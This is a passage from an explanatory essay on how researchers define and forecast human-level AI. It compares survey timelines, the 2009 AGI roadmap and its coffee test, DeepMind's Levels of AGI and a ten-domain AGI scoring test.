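| Full automation of labor, AI Impacts | For every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" | 774 researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

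Müller and Bostrom's definition referred to "most" professions and a "typical" human, whereas AI Impacts' definition covered every task and required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. A machine that met the AI Impacts definition would exceed human-equivalence and be transhuman in the older vocabulary. AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

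The 2026 panel's definition excludes physical work and allows failure on a tenth of the tasks. It fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't shift as jobs change. A system at the five-times limit would qualify as AGI but would be too expensive to replace most of the people it outperforms, so the panel's AGI lies between AI Impacts' two meanings of human-level. In a footnote, the institute describes the bar differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

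In most respects the panel's target is easier than AI Impacts' HLMI. A machine that does every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers should easily meet the panel's criteria, though it would also have to be on sale. Even so, the panel's median date was 2050, three years later than the researchers' 2047 for HLMI. Because the groups and the questions both differed, this gap cannot be attributed to the definitions alone.

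Some looser definitions of AGI produce much earlier dates. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for, and 22.3% of them said such a system already exists. The sample is too small to represent the field.

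### How the surveys produce a date

To get the AI Impacts dates, Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities and fitted a smooth curve to them, which gave that person's probability of HLMI by any given year. They then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. The dates are often called medians, but they come from this average curve rather than from the middle answer.

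The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Both kinds of answer give points on the same curve, but the first implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second within 34. The published figure gives the two forms of the question equal weight, although nobody knows which is more accurate.

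Forecasts also depend on who answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, report that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference.

Panelists in 2026 first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's view, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

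Even that figure is a forecast of what panelists will say, which may differ from what is true. The institute had reported an earlier answer as a plain probability, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. After criticism, it changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose a particular description of AI in 2030.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

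In every AI Impacts survey, researchers have predicted that full automation will arrive decades after HLMI. It should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Answers collected | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap in years |
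|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes its methods and results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers still do not know why the gap is so large.

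The gap may come from different groups of respondents thinking about different things, rather than from individual researchers contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues often put different versions of a question to different random groups, and they treat HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This gave them a specific obstacle to consider, which respondents asked about "every task" may not have had in mind. Asking about HLMI after the same questions about jobs would test this explanation.

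Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint that respondents might also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated give this idea little support. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Apart from healthcare, few of these jobs are mainly physical.

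Respondents may instead have predicted when AI would be adopted. Employers may take years to use a technology that already works, and forecasters do treat ability and employment separately. Tetlock and his co-authors (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only small declines in the share of people in the labour force.

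Survey respondents were told to judge full automation by capability, not economic deployment, but the question is easy to misread as one about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text under human direction, so the mistake is weak evidence of how survey respondents read the question.

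Even if all of them misread it, an ordinary adoption lag would be too short to explain the gap. Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it could do 90% of them. He puts the equivalent lag for personal computers at about 20 years. Automating the last few occupations would take longer than automating half of them, but 69 years is still a very long lag.

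The early part of the forecasts is also hard to reconcile with a fixed lag, which would delay every point on the curve equally. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The gap was ten years at the 10% mark and 69 years at the 50% mark.

Averaging the curves could produce that pattern if a sizeable minority thinks full automation will never happen. Suppose 40% of respondents give it no chance. The average curve then reaches 50% only when the other 60% are, on average, 83% confident. The sceptics matter much less at the 10% mark, because the others need to be only 17% confident. Grace and colleagues received some answers of "never", which they entered as 100 million years. Averaging would explain how doubt about full automation leads to such a late date, but not why people doubt it more than they doubt HLMI. Only the HLMI question told respondents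 to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a catastrophe to halt research could consistently give full automation a lower chance.

The most likely causes seem to be the order of the questions and averaging sceptics with everyone else, though neither has been shown to account for the whole gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, proposes combining the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast, and expresses moderate confidence that this would be an improvement. It would be if both groups were describing the same event, but otherwise the combined date would not match any event that anyone had in mind. The analysis expresses very high confidence in a simpler change, showing the range of individual answers.

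### What a planner can take from the dates

A planner should first check whether a forecast covers the right kind of machine. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks about machines cheaper than people, and the 2026 panel allows at most five times the human cost. Neither gives a date for human-level AI regardless of cost, which is the milestone AI Impacts links to destructive behaviour. That milestone cannot come later than a cheap system with the same abilities, so a security team that plans around 2047 or 2050 is probably allowing itself too much time.

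The team also has reason to consider the early end of the forecasts. In 2023, the researchers who put an even chance of HLMI at 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. That chance may not justify much change in what a school system teaches, but a laboratory that would need years to build its safeguards has to take it more seriously.

The recent shift towards earlier dates is less informative than it looks. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year closer on average over the same period, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so those dates had little room to move closer. Still, the change in the HLMI date seems to reflect something besides the list of tasks, perhaps a general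 impression of how fast the field is moving.

No one can yet check the long-range forecasts, but AI nearly reached the level in one of the 2026 panel's shorter-range forecasts before the survey closed. The research group METR measures AI by the length of software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. When the survey began on April 20, the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took an expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. One fast result doesn't prove that the experts' 2050 date for AGI is too late, but it is a reason not to treat that date as cautious.

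The latest AI Impacts figures have a similar weakness. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answer was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. Most researchers therefore did not share Yudkowsky's expectation of a quick passage to far greater intelligence, though the median answer did not rule it out. The question also assumed a starting point already above human workers at every task.

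Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans. Their examples of such evidence are AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Nilsson's fraction could serve as such evidence for employment policy. Measuring it requires only a fixed list of jobs and people to test the machines on them every year, not a forecast.

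## The 2009 roadmap to human-level AGI

Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs a machine can do, is of little use to a team whose machine cannot yet do any. In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan the stages before a machine can do a job. Their plan appeared in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). Its twelve authors, including Ben Goertzel, admit that they began with no well-defined starting point and no agreed target.

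### Planning without an agreed target

A technology roadmap usually shows a single line of milestones from a known start to a desired result. Adams and colleagues had neither a starting point nor an end point, so they modeled theirs on an ordinary road map. They first described the landscape, then marked places on it, and left each research team to choose its own route.

The researchers' final goal was a system that could match and "possibly exceed" human performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities, which doesn't separate human-level from transhuman AI. As a practical aim, they adopted Nilsson's goal of a general, teachable system. They thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure was practically impossible because human intelligence varies so much. One person can be much better in one field than in another, and two people with similar overall ability can have different strengths.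 Cognitive science also offered no complete list of competencies to measure, so the researchers drew up an intuitive list of 14 areas, including perception, memory, emotion and quantitative skill.

Variation among people is a good reason to distrust a single score, but a weaker objection to measuring each ability separately against a stated group of people, as Burnell and colleagues later proposed.

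Adams and colleagues adapted their requirements for the machine from two lists that researchers Laird and Wray published in 2010. One gives eight characteristics of suitable agents, tasks and environments, such as the presence of other agents and limits on computing power. The other gives twelve requirements for the system's design, such as holding beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive. The roadmap adds that the environment must be open, so that a system can't rely on a fixed library of objects. A system may also change its own structure as it learns, as long as no programmer intervenes. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would fail this condition, because moving it to insurance work would have required significant reprogramming.

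The landscape is based on two theories of child development. Its vertical axis follows Jean Piaget's four stages: perception and movement (up to age 2), mental images and language (2 to 6), basic logic and number (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about hypothetical cases. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the child's social world: the gradual shift from speech to silent thought, the tasks a child can do only with help, and the tools a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence lies at the far end of both axes.

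The horizontal axis is hard to use because a system's position on it is mostly a matter of judgment. Piaget's stages have ages attached, but Vygotsky's ideas describe abilities that overlap. For example, a child can use picture books while still learning to think silently.

### The scenarios

The roadmap's milestones are scenarios, each of which combines tasks with an environment and rules for interacting with it. Adams and colleagues tied tasks to environments because a system that succeeds in one setting may not succeed in another. The self-driving cars built for a desert race, for example, needed significant rethinking before they could compete in a city.

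| Scenario | What the system must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn to succeed at many games, including some its developers have never seen | It gets only the picture, sound and score, and works the ordinary controls |
| Preschool | Show abilities like a young child's while building with blocks, talking, playing ball and acting | It has a robot body or a virtual one |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's assessments | It must connect pictures with text and, later, criticise an author's purpose |
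| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as a film, or describe a film in words | It need not interact with anyone |
| School | Make progress in a real high-school class, where it appears on a screen as a virtual student | It receives everything in symbolic form, so it needs no vision or hearing |
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's home | It needs a robot body |

The article mentions seven scenarios but has headings for only these six. The total is probably seven because the robot and virtual preschools count as two, as they do in the article's list of example tasks.

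Any list of tasks encourages what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a simple selector that picks the right one. To discourage this, they recommend a few dozen related tasks in a setting that the developers can't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. Many of the tasks would also test learning, which is harder to program in advance.

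### Making coffee in a stranger's home

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2007 that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test. The robot starts outside an ordinary home. It must get someone to answer the door, explain itself and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, find the coffee and equipment, work out how to use them, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots.

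The robot's example tasks include following a pointing finger, avoiding pets and recognising that it has knocked on the wrong door. It should also know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

The article gives no pass mark, number of homes or time limit. It says a ten-year-old with a week's practice could make coffee in the vast majority of homes, so a 90% success rate would be a reasonable standard. If the seven steps above were independent and the robot could not recover from a mistake, it would need to succeed at each step 98.5% of the time to reach 90% overall. At 95% per step, it would succeed in only 70% of homes. Evaluators would also need to test the robot in many homes, because even a perfect record in 30 would show, with 95% confidence, only that its true success rate was above about 90%.

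Robots can now do parts of the test. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a wheeled robot called Memo filling an espresso machine's filter, brewing the coffee and delivering it in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. The demonstration took place in only one kitchen, and Memo did not have to search through a series of strangers' homes.

The company Figure has tested its humanoid robot in unfamiliar homes, but on other chores. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. It completed 56% of whole tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that any attempt that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently reviewed.

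Moving a system to a new home can also change what it does well. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma, a fairly small AI model, in simulated homes. In ten new homes, it passed 42% of the 174 tasks that a scripted program could complete. It would have passed 60% if it had done as well as it did in the benchmark's main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, a mistake it had not made in the main house.

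The rules of the coffee test also need updating. The roadmap forbids physical help but doesn't mention remote control, so a person could supply the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that remote human operators still handle chores that home robots cannot do alone.

Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test "extremely difficult to cheat", because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Results from the company Figure give this some support. Its success rate was only 9% without broad training on human behaviour, even with the same task-specific data, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

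But developers can also train a robot extensively on one chore. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. A robot with enough of this training might pass the coffee test but be unable to make tea. Evaluators could check for this by adding an unannounced chore.

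### The problem of partial progress

In the survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) claimed that testing whether a machine has reached human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward. His examples were the Turing test and a robot that graduates from school or university. He wrote that measures of partial progress were more "controversial and problematic".

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) had already suggested, in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, that general intelligence depends on many components working together. Suppose it needs ten. A system with all ten is human-level, one with eight is severely impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. If, for each task, a simple specialised program works better than the six-component system, every test of partial progress would favour the specialised program.

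*RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots, includes one in which the coffee machine and cup are ready and the robot only has to press a button to start and stop the coffee while the lighting changes. A machine built only to press buttons could do this, so success would be weak evidence of progress towards a robot that can find and use a stranger's coffee machine. Goertzel and Wigmore list the coffee test itself among those that some researchers expect narrow AI to pass, which conflicts with the roadmap's claim that cheating would be hard.

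They conclude that developers needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since a promising system may have none. But a hopeless system may have none either, so a funder would have no way to tell the two apart. They say they would welcome a good measure of progress, and other researchers offered some in comments on the post. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had learned each skill on its way to making coffee. Goertzel replied that a developer could program the final skills in advance and reveal them gradually. Russell Wallace suggested using many tests, but Goertzel objected that the ranking of systems would depend on how evaluators weighted the tests.

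The roadmap gives a more hopeful view of measuring progress. It says that good performance in half of the 14 competency areas, across several scenarios, would justify a claim of very substantial progress, and that 90%, or about 13 areas, would mean a system was almost at human-level AGI. But if Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a project's score might stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, so the percentage would be a poor guide to the work remaining. Goertzel still kept looking for a measure, and in 2014 he and Yu proposed one in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, based on how well a system answers standard queries about key aspects of human-like intelligence.

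### Which scenarios current systems would pass

Current language models would probably pass most of the reading assessments and the simpler story tasks, since language is among their strongest abilities. Evaluators would need new stories, because the old ones may be in the models' training data. The games in the video-game scenario range from something simpler than *Pong* to three-dimensional adventures, so the result would depend on which ones the evaluators choose and whether the system's training data included descriptions of them.

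In the school scenario, the student starts with a few basic concepts and learns from the textbook during the year. A language model has usually learned much of the textbook's content before the first lesson. It could therefore do well in the exams without showing the progress that the scenario is meant to measure, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests that progress would be harder. The scenario also includes grades for how the system approaches problems, how it gets on with the other students and whether they learn more with it in the class, none of which can be judged from exam results.

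In the preschool, a system's results depend on its body. One task is to say where Sam will look for a ball that someone moved while he was out of the room. A language model can attempt this in text, but it needs arms to work with blocks. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms. The model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a trickier task.

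AI systems have gained abilities in nearly the reverse of the order in which humans develop them. Systems can answer questions from a high-school textbook, which belongs to Piaget's last stage, but struggle with physical tasks that suit a young child. As late as December 2026, DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet attempted. Adams and colleagues refused to rank competencies, because some research teams began with perception and movement and others with language and logic, so they did not predict that AI would follow the human order. But they arranged the scenarios by human stages, and a planner who read the map as a timetable would have expected capable household robots too early.

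Goertzel's claim about final success holds while machines are far from the goal. No formula is needed to see that no robot has attended university as an ordinary student. The claim becomes less convincing as machines get closer, because the proposed tests are not equivalent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the coffee test, the university test and Nilsson's employment test as possible definitions, and suggests that each is harder than the one before. A machine that passed only the coffee test would be an AGI under that definition but not under the other two. A chat program might pass the Turing test but fail all three.

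His claim about partial progress also holds, though his explanation fits current systems poorly. These systems have large gaps in their abilities yet do many useful things, whereas judging by the ten-component example, one would expect them to do very little. Berliner Zeitung describes researchers using Astra, a model that OpenAI promotes mainly for operating computers, to direct a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen. The robot slowly gathered bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk. The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, but an unfinished general system was doing work outside its main purpose.

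Partial progress is still hard to measure, but now because current systems produce plenty of intermediate results and evaluators disagree about how to combine them.

### "General" or "human-level"

Goertzel had objected to the term "human-level" before he helped write a roadmap with the term in its title. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) preferred "general" because people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a human level hard to define for machines that don't resemble people. In another article, Goertzel (2007) said that the term also sets the goal too low, since he doubted that humans are very intelligent compared with all possible minds.

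The word "general" doesn't imply a human-like balance of abilities, but it doesn't set a higher goal either. Goertzel and Pennachin loosely describe AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. A versatile but mediocre system could qualify, so a project aiming for AGI would still have to decide how good its system should be.

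Some researchers hoped to define the ultimate goal precisely with mathematics. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, define intelligence as the average reward a system would earn across all possible environments of a certain kind, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. A realistic kitchen would need a very long description and would hardly affect the score. Adams and colleagues point out that such a definition leaves out the human level. Human intelligence is suited to the kinds of environment in which it develops, and nobody had described those mathematically.

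### The stated goals of 72 projects

The roadmap ended with a call for research teams to work on shared scenarios. A decade later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active AGI project for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They identified 72, with links to 37 countries, and some shared staff or ideas. Itamar Arel, Joscha Bach and Stuart Shapiro, who co-wrote the roadmap, had led projects that were active in 2017 but had since stopped, while Goertzel led two that continued.

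In their survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted each project's goals into six categories. They counted only explicit public statements by the project or its team, and a project could have several goals.

| Stated goal | What the AGI is for | Projects | Share of the 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | Benefiting humanity, for example by reducing poverty or disease | 38 | 53% |
| Intellectualist | Advancing knowledge, or the achievement of building it | 26 | 36% |
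| Transhumanist | Benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 5 | 7% |
| Profit | Making money for its builders | 3 | 4% |
| Ecocentric | Benefiting natural ecosystems | 3 | 4% |
| Animal welfare | Benefiting nonhuman animals | 3 | 4% |
| Unspecified | Too little public information to tell | 18 | 25% |

The numbers add up to more than 72 because 19 projects stated more than one goal. Each project also counts equally, so a one-person hobby project has the same weight as DeepMind, which had more than a hundred times as many staff.

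Public statements don't always reveal motives. Only three of the 45 projects at companies gave profit as a goal, and another three explicitly rejected it, but Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that other companies may have wanted profit without saying so. They also had to interpret some answers. For example, they coded DeepMind's interest in climate change as humanitarian because DeepMind mentioned it among humanity's challenges, though it could have been ecocentric.

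All six categories classify projects by what their AGI is for, regardless of how intelligent it should be. A project to cure diseases would be humanitarian whether it aimed for human-level AI or superintelligence. Even "transhumanist" refers to the beings who would benefit, so it doesn't identify projects that aimed to build transhuman AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects aimed at AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence without counting them separately, and they note that developers seldom used the terms "human-level intelligence" and "superintelligence". The 54 projects that stated a purpose may therefore have been no clearer about their intended level of intelligence than the other 18.

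## Two attempts to score human-level AI: Levels of AGI and the ten-ability test

A developer who wants to say how intelligent a system should be needs a scale with the human level marked on it, and researchers have proposed two. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels, mostly by the share of skilled adults a system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues) gives each system a percentage, and 100% means AGI. The same system can score well on one scale and badly on the other, mainly because the two scales treat a missing ability differently.

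### Six principles and six levels

Before proposing their levels, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, including the Turing test, the coffee test and OpenAI's definition, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thought to qualify. It should require both breadth and good performance. It should cover cognitive tasks but not physical ones, and include metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should require that a system could do the work, not that anyone has deployed it, because laws and customs can delay deployment. The tests should resemble tasks that people value, even if those are harder to grade automatically. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI and an end point.

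| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses that name. Each level applies to both narrow and general systems. IBM's Watson, for instance, is a Competent narrow AI. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other tasks. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level the researchers thought best matched most earlier definitions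 of AGI.

The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, because what a system can do may differ from what people let it do. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. For example, a hospital could use an Expert-level system only as a consultant, and the system would keep its performance level.

### What "most tasks" leaves open

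To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't say what fraction counts as "most", which could mean 51% or 95%. They also don't list the tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard list. How evaluators divide up the tasks matters as much as the fraction. A system that fails at mathematics loses one point if mathematics is a single task, but five if arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are separate tasks.

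Morris and colleagues compare systems only with "skilled adults". They compare a system's English writing, for example, with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule is sensible for one task, but it raises the standard when the tasks are specialised. Suppose one adult in ten has a certain skill, and everyone with the skill performs better than everyone without it. The median skilled adult is then at the 95th percentile of all adults. If only one in a hundred has the skill, the median skilled adult is at the 99.5th percentile.

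No single person can match the median lawyer, the median chemist and the median Welsh translator at their own work. If the list of tasks includes many such skills, a Competent AGI would have a far wider range than any human, and the older vocabulary would probably class it as transhuman. If the list contains mainly everyday tasks, a Competent AGI would be much closer to an ordinary adult, but a company could announce either system as "Level 2".

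A level also doesn't show which tasks a system is good at. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become skilled in chemical engineering before it becomes skilled in ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous. They suggest that developers document each system's mix of levels across different tasks.

### From "most tasks" to a floor

In their 2026 paper on jagged profiles, Morris and colleagues now describe a system's level as the "floor" of its general capability, with its special strengths rising above that floor as spikes. A system that performs at the Expert level on 70% of tasks and fails the rest has Expert performance on "most" tasks, but its floor is very low. The researchers give no formula for locating the floor, so evaluators still have to decide whether one bad result lowers it.

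They do give a formula for unevenness, the jaggedness index. It is the standard deviation of a system's results on the human-based scale described earlier, after evaluators cap each result, for instance at three standard deviations above or below the human average. On the tests of mathematics and visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index of 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro an index of 0.91, so the newer model was more even. The index is of little use without the level, because a system that is equally bad at everything would have an index of zero.

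Morris and colleagues also suggest that how even a system's abilities are may affect jobs. Systems with uneven abilities would tend to assist workers, since people would remain better at some part of the work. Systems with even abilities might have little effect until they became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. The paper presents no data for this hypothesis. Still, a project could use the two measures to set a more exact goal than "human-level" by specifying a minimum for every ability and a maximum for the dangerous ones.

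### How the ten-ability test works

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To turn this into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-supported model of human abilities in psychology. Psychologists developed it by analysing the results of large numbers of people on many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

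The test leaves out physical abilities and divides the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system's AGI score is the sum of its domain scores. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, and a tester gives the system tasks for each ability and decides how many points it has earned. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 scored 7 in this domain, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

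| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction and adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and most images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, and some tests of fluency |
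| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, and parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music and part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Fourati's averages, discussed earlier, start from a total of 58% for GPT-5.

GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of people it outperforms. A score of 100% represents mastery of every tested area, which Hendrycks and colleagues would not expect of everyone with a college degree, so an ordinary graduate might score well below that. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without human scores, nobody can tell how many of GPT-5's 43 missing points a typical graduate would also miss.

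About two-fifths of the 30-point increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 reflects new kinds of input and output. Ten points came from visual and auditory processing, where the tested version of GPT-4 scored zero because it could neither see nor hear. Two more came from working memory for images and for links between different kinds of input. Long-term memory storage did not improve, so extending the trend to 100% would mean predicting progress in a domain that had shown none.

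These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the published scores, but they are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

### GPT-5 on both scales

The score tables divide the ten domains into 47 narrower abilities, which can serve as a rough list of tasks for the DeepMind levels. Scores convert to levels only approximately, because the tables give points on each task while the levels use percentiles of skilled adults.

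| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability score | 27% | 57% |
| Narrow abilities with full points | 10 of 47 (21%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| Narrow abilities with at least some points | 15 of 47 (32%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Points in the weakest domain | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

If only full points count as matching the median skilled adult, GPT-5 passes on fewer than half of the abilities. It stays at Level 1, Emerging AGI, along with GPT-4, even though its ten-ability score is more than double GPT-4's. If partial points are enough, because median adults would lose some points too, GPT-5 passes on 62% of the abilities and becomes a Competent AGI. On the 2026 reading, with the floor taken literally, GPT-5 may not even reach Level 1, since an unskilled human can remember what happened yesterday and GPT-5 can't.

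The two scales' results would differ more clearly for a better system. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that scores 90% overall but zero in long-term memory storage, so it earns every other point. It would have full points in 44 of the 47 abilities, or 94%, making it at least a Competent AGI under the 2023 rule. It would fall short of AGI on the ten-ability test, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it. A company that planned to stop at human-level AI would stop under the 2023 rule but keep building under the ten-ability test.

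The more useful standard depends on the work. "Most tasks" suits work that only involves answering separate legal questions, because a system could answer those without long-term memory. A case that lasts a year needs that memory, so a requirement to pass in every domain suits it better.

### Whether equal weights matter

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the test a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would still earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They weighted every domain equally to favour breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend that evaluators publish the score for each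 domain along with the total.

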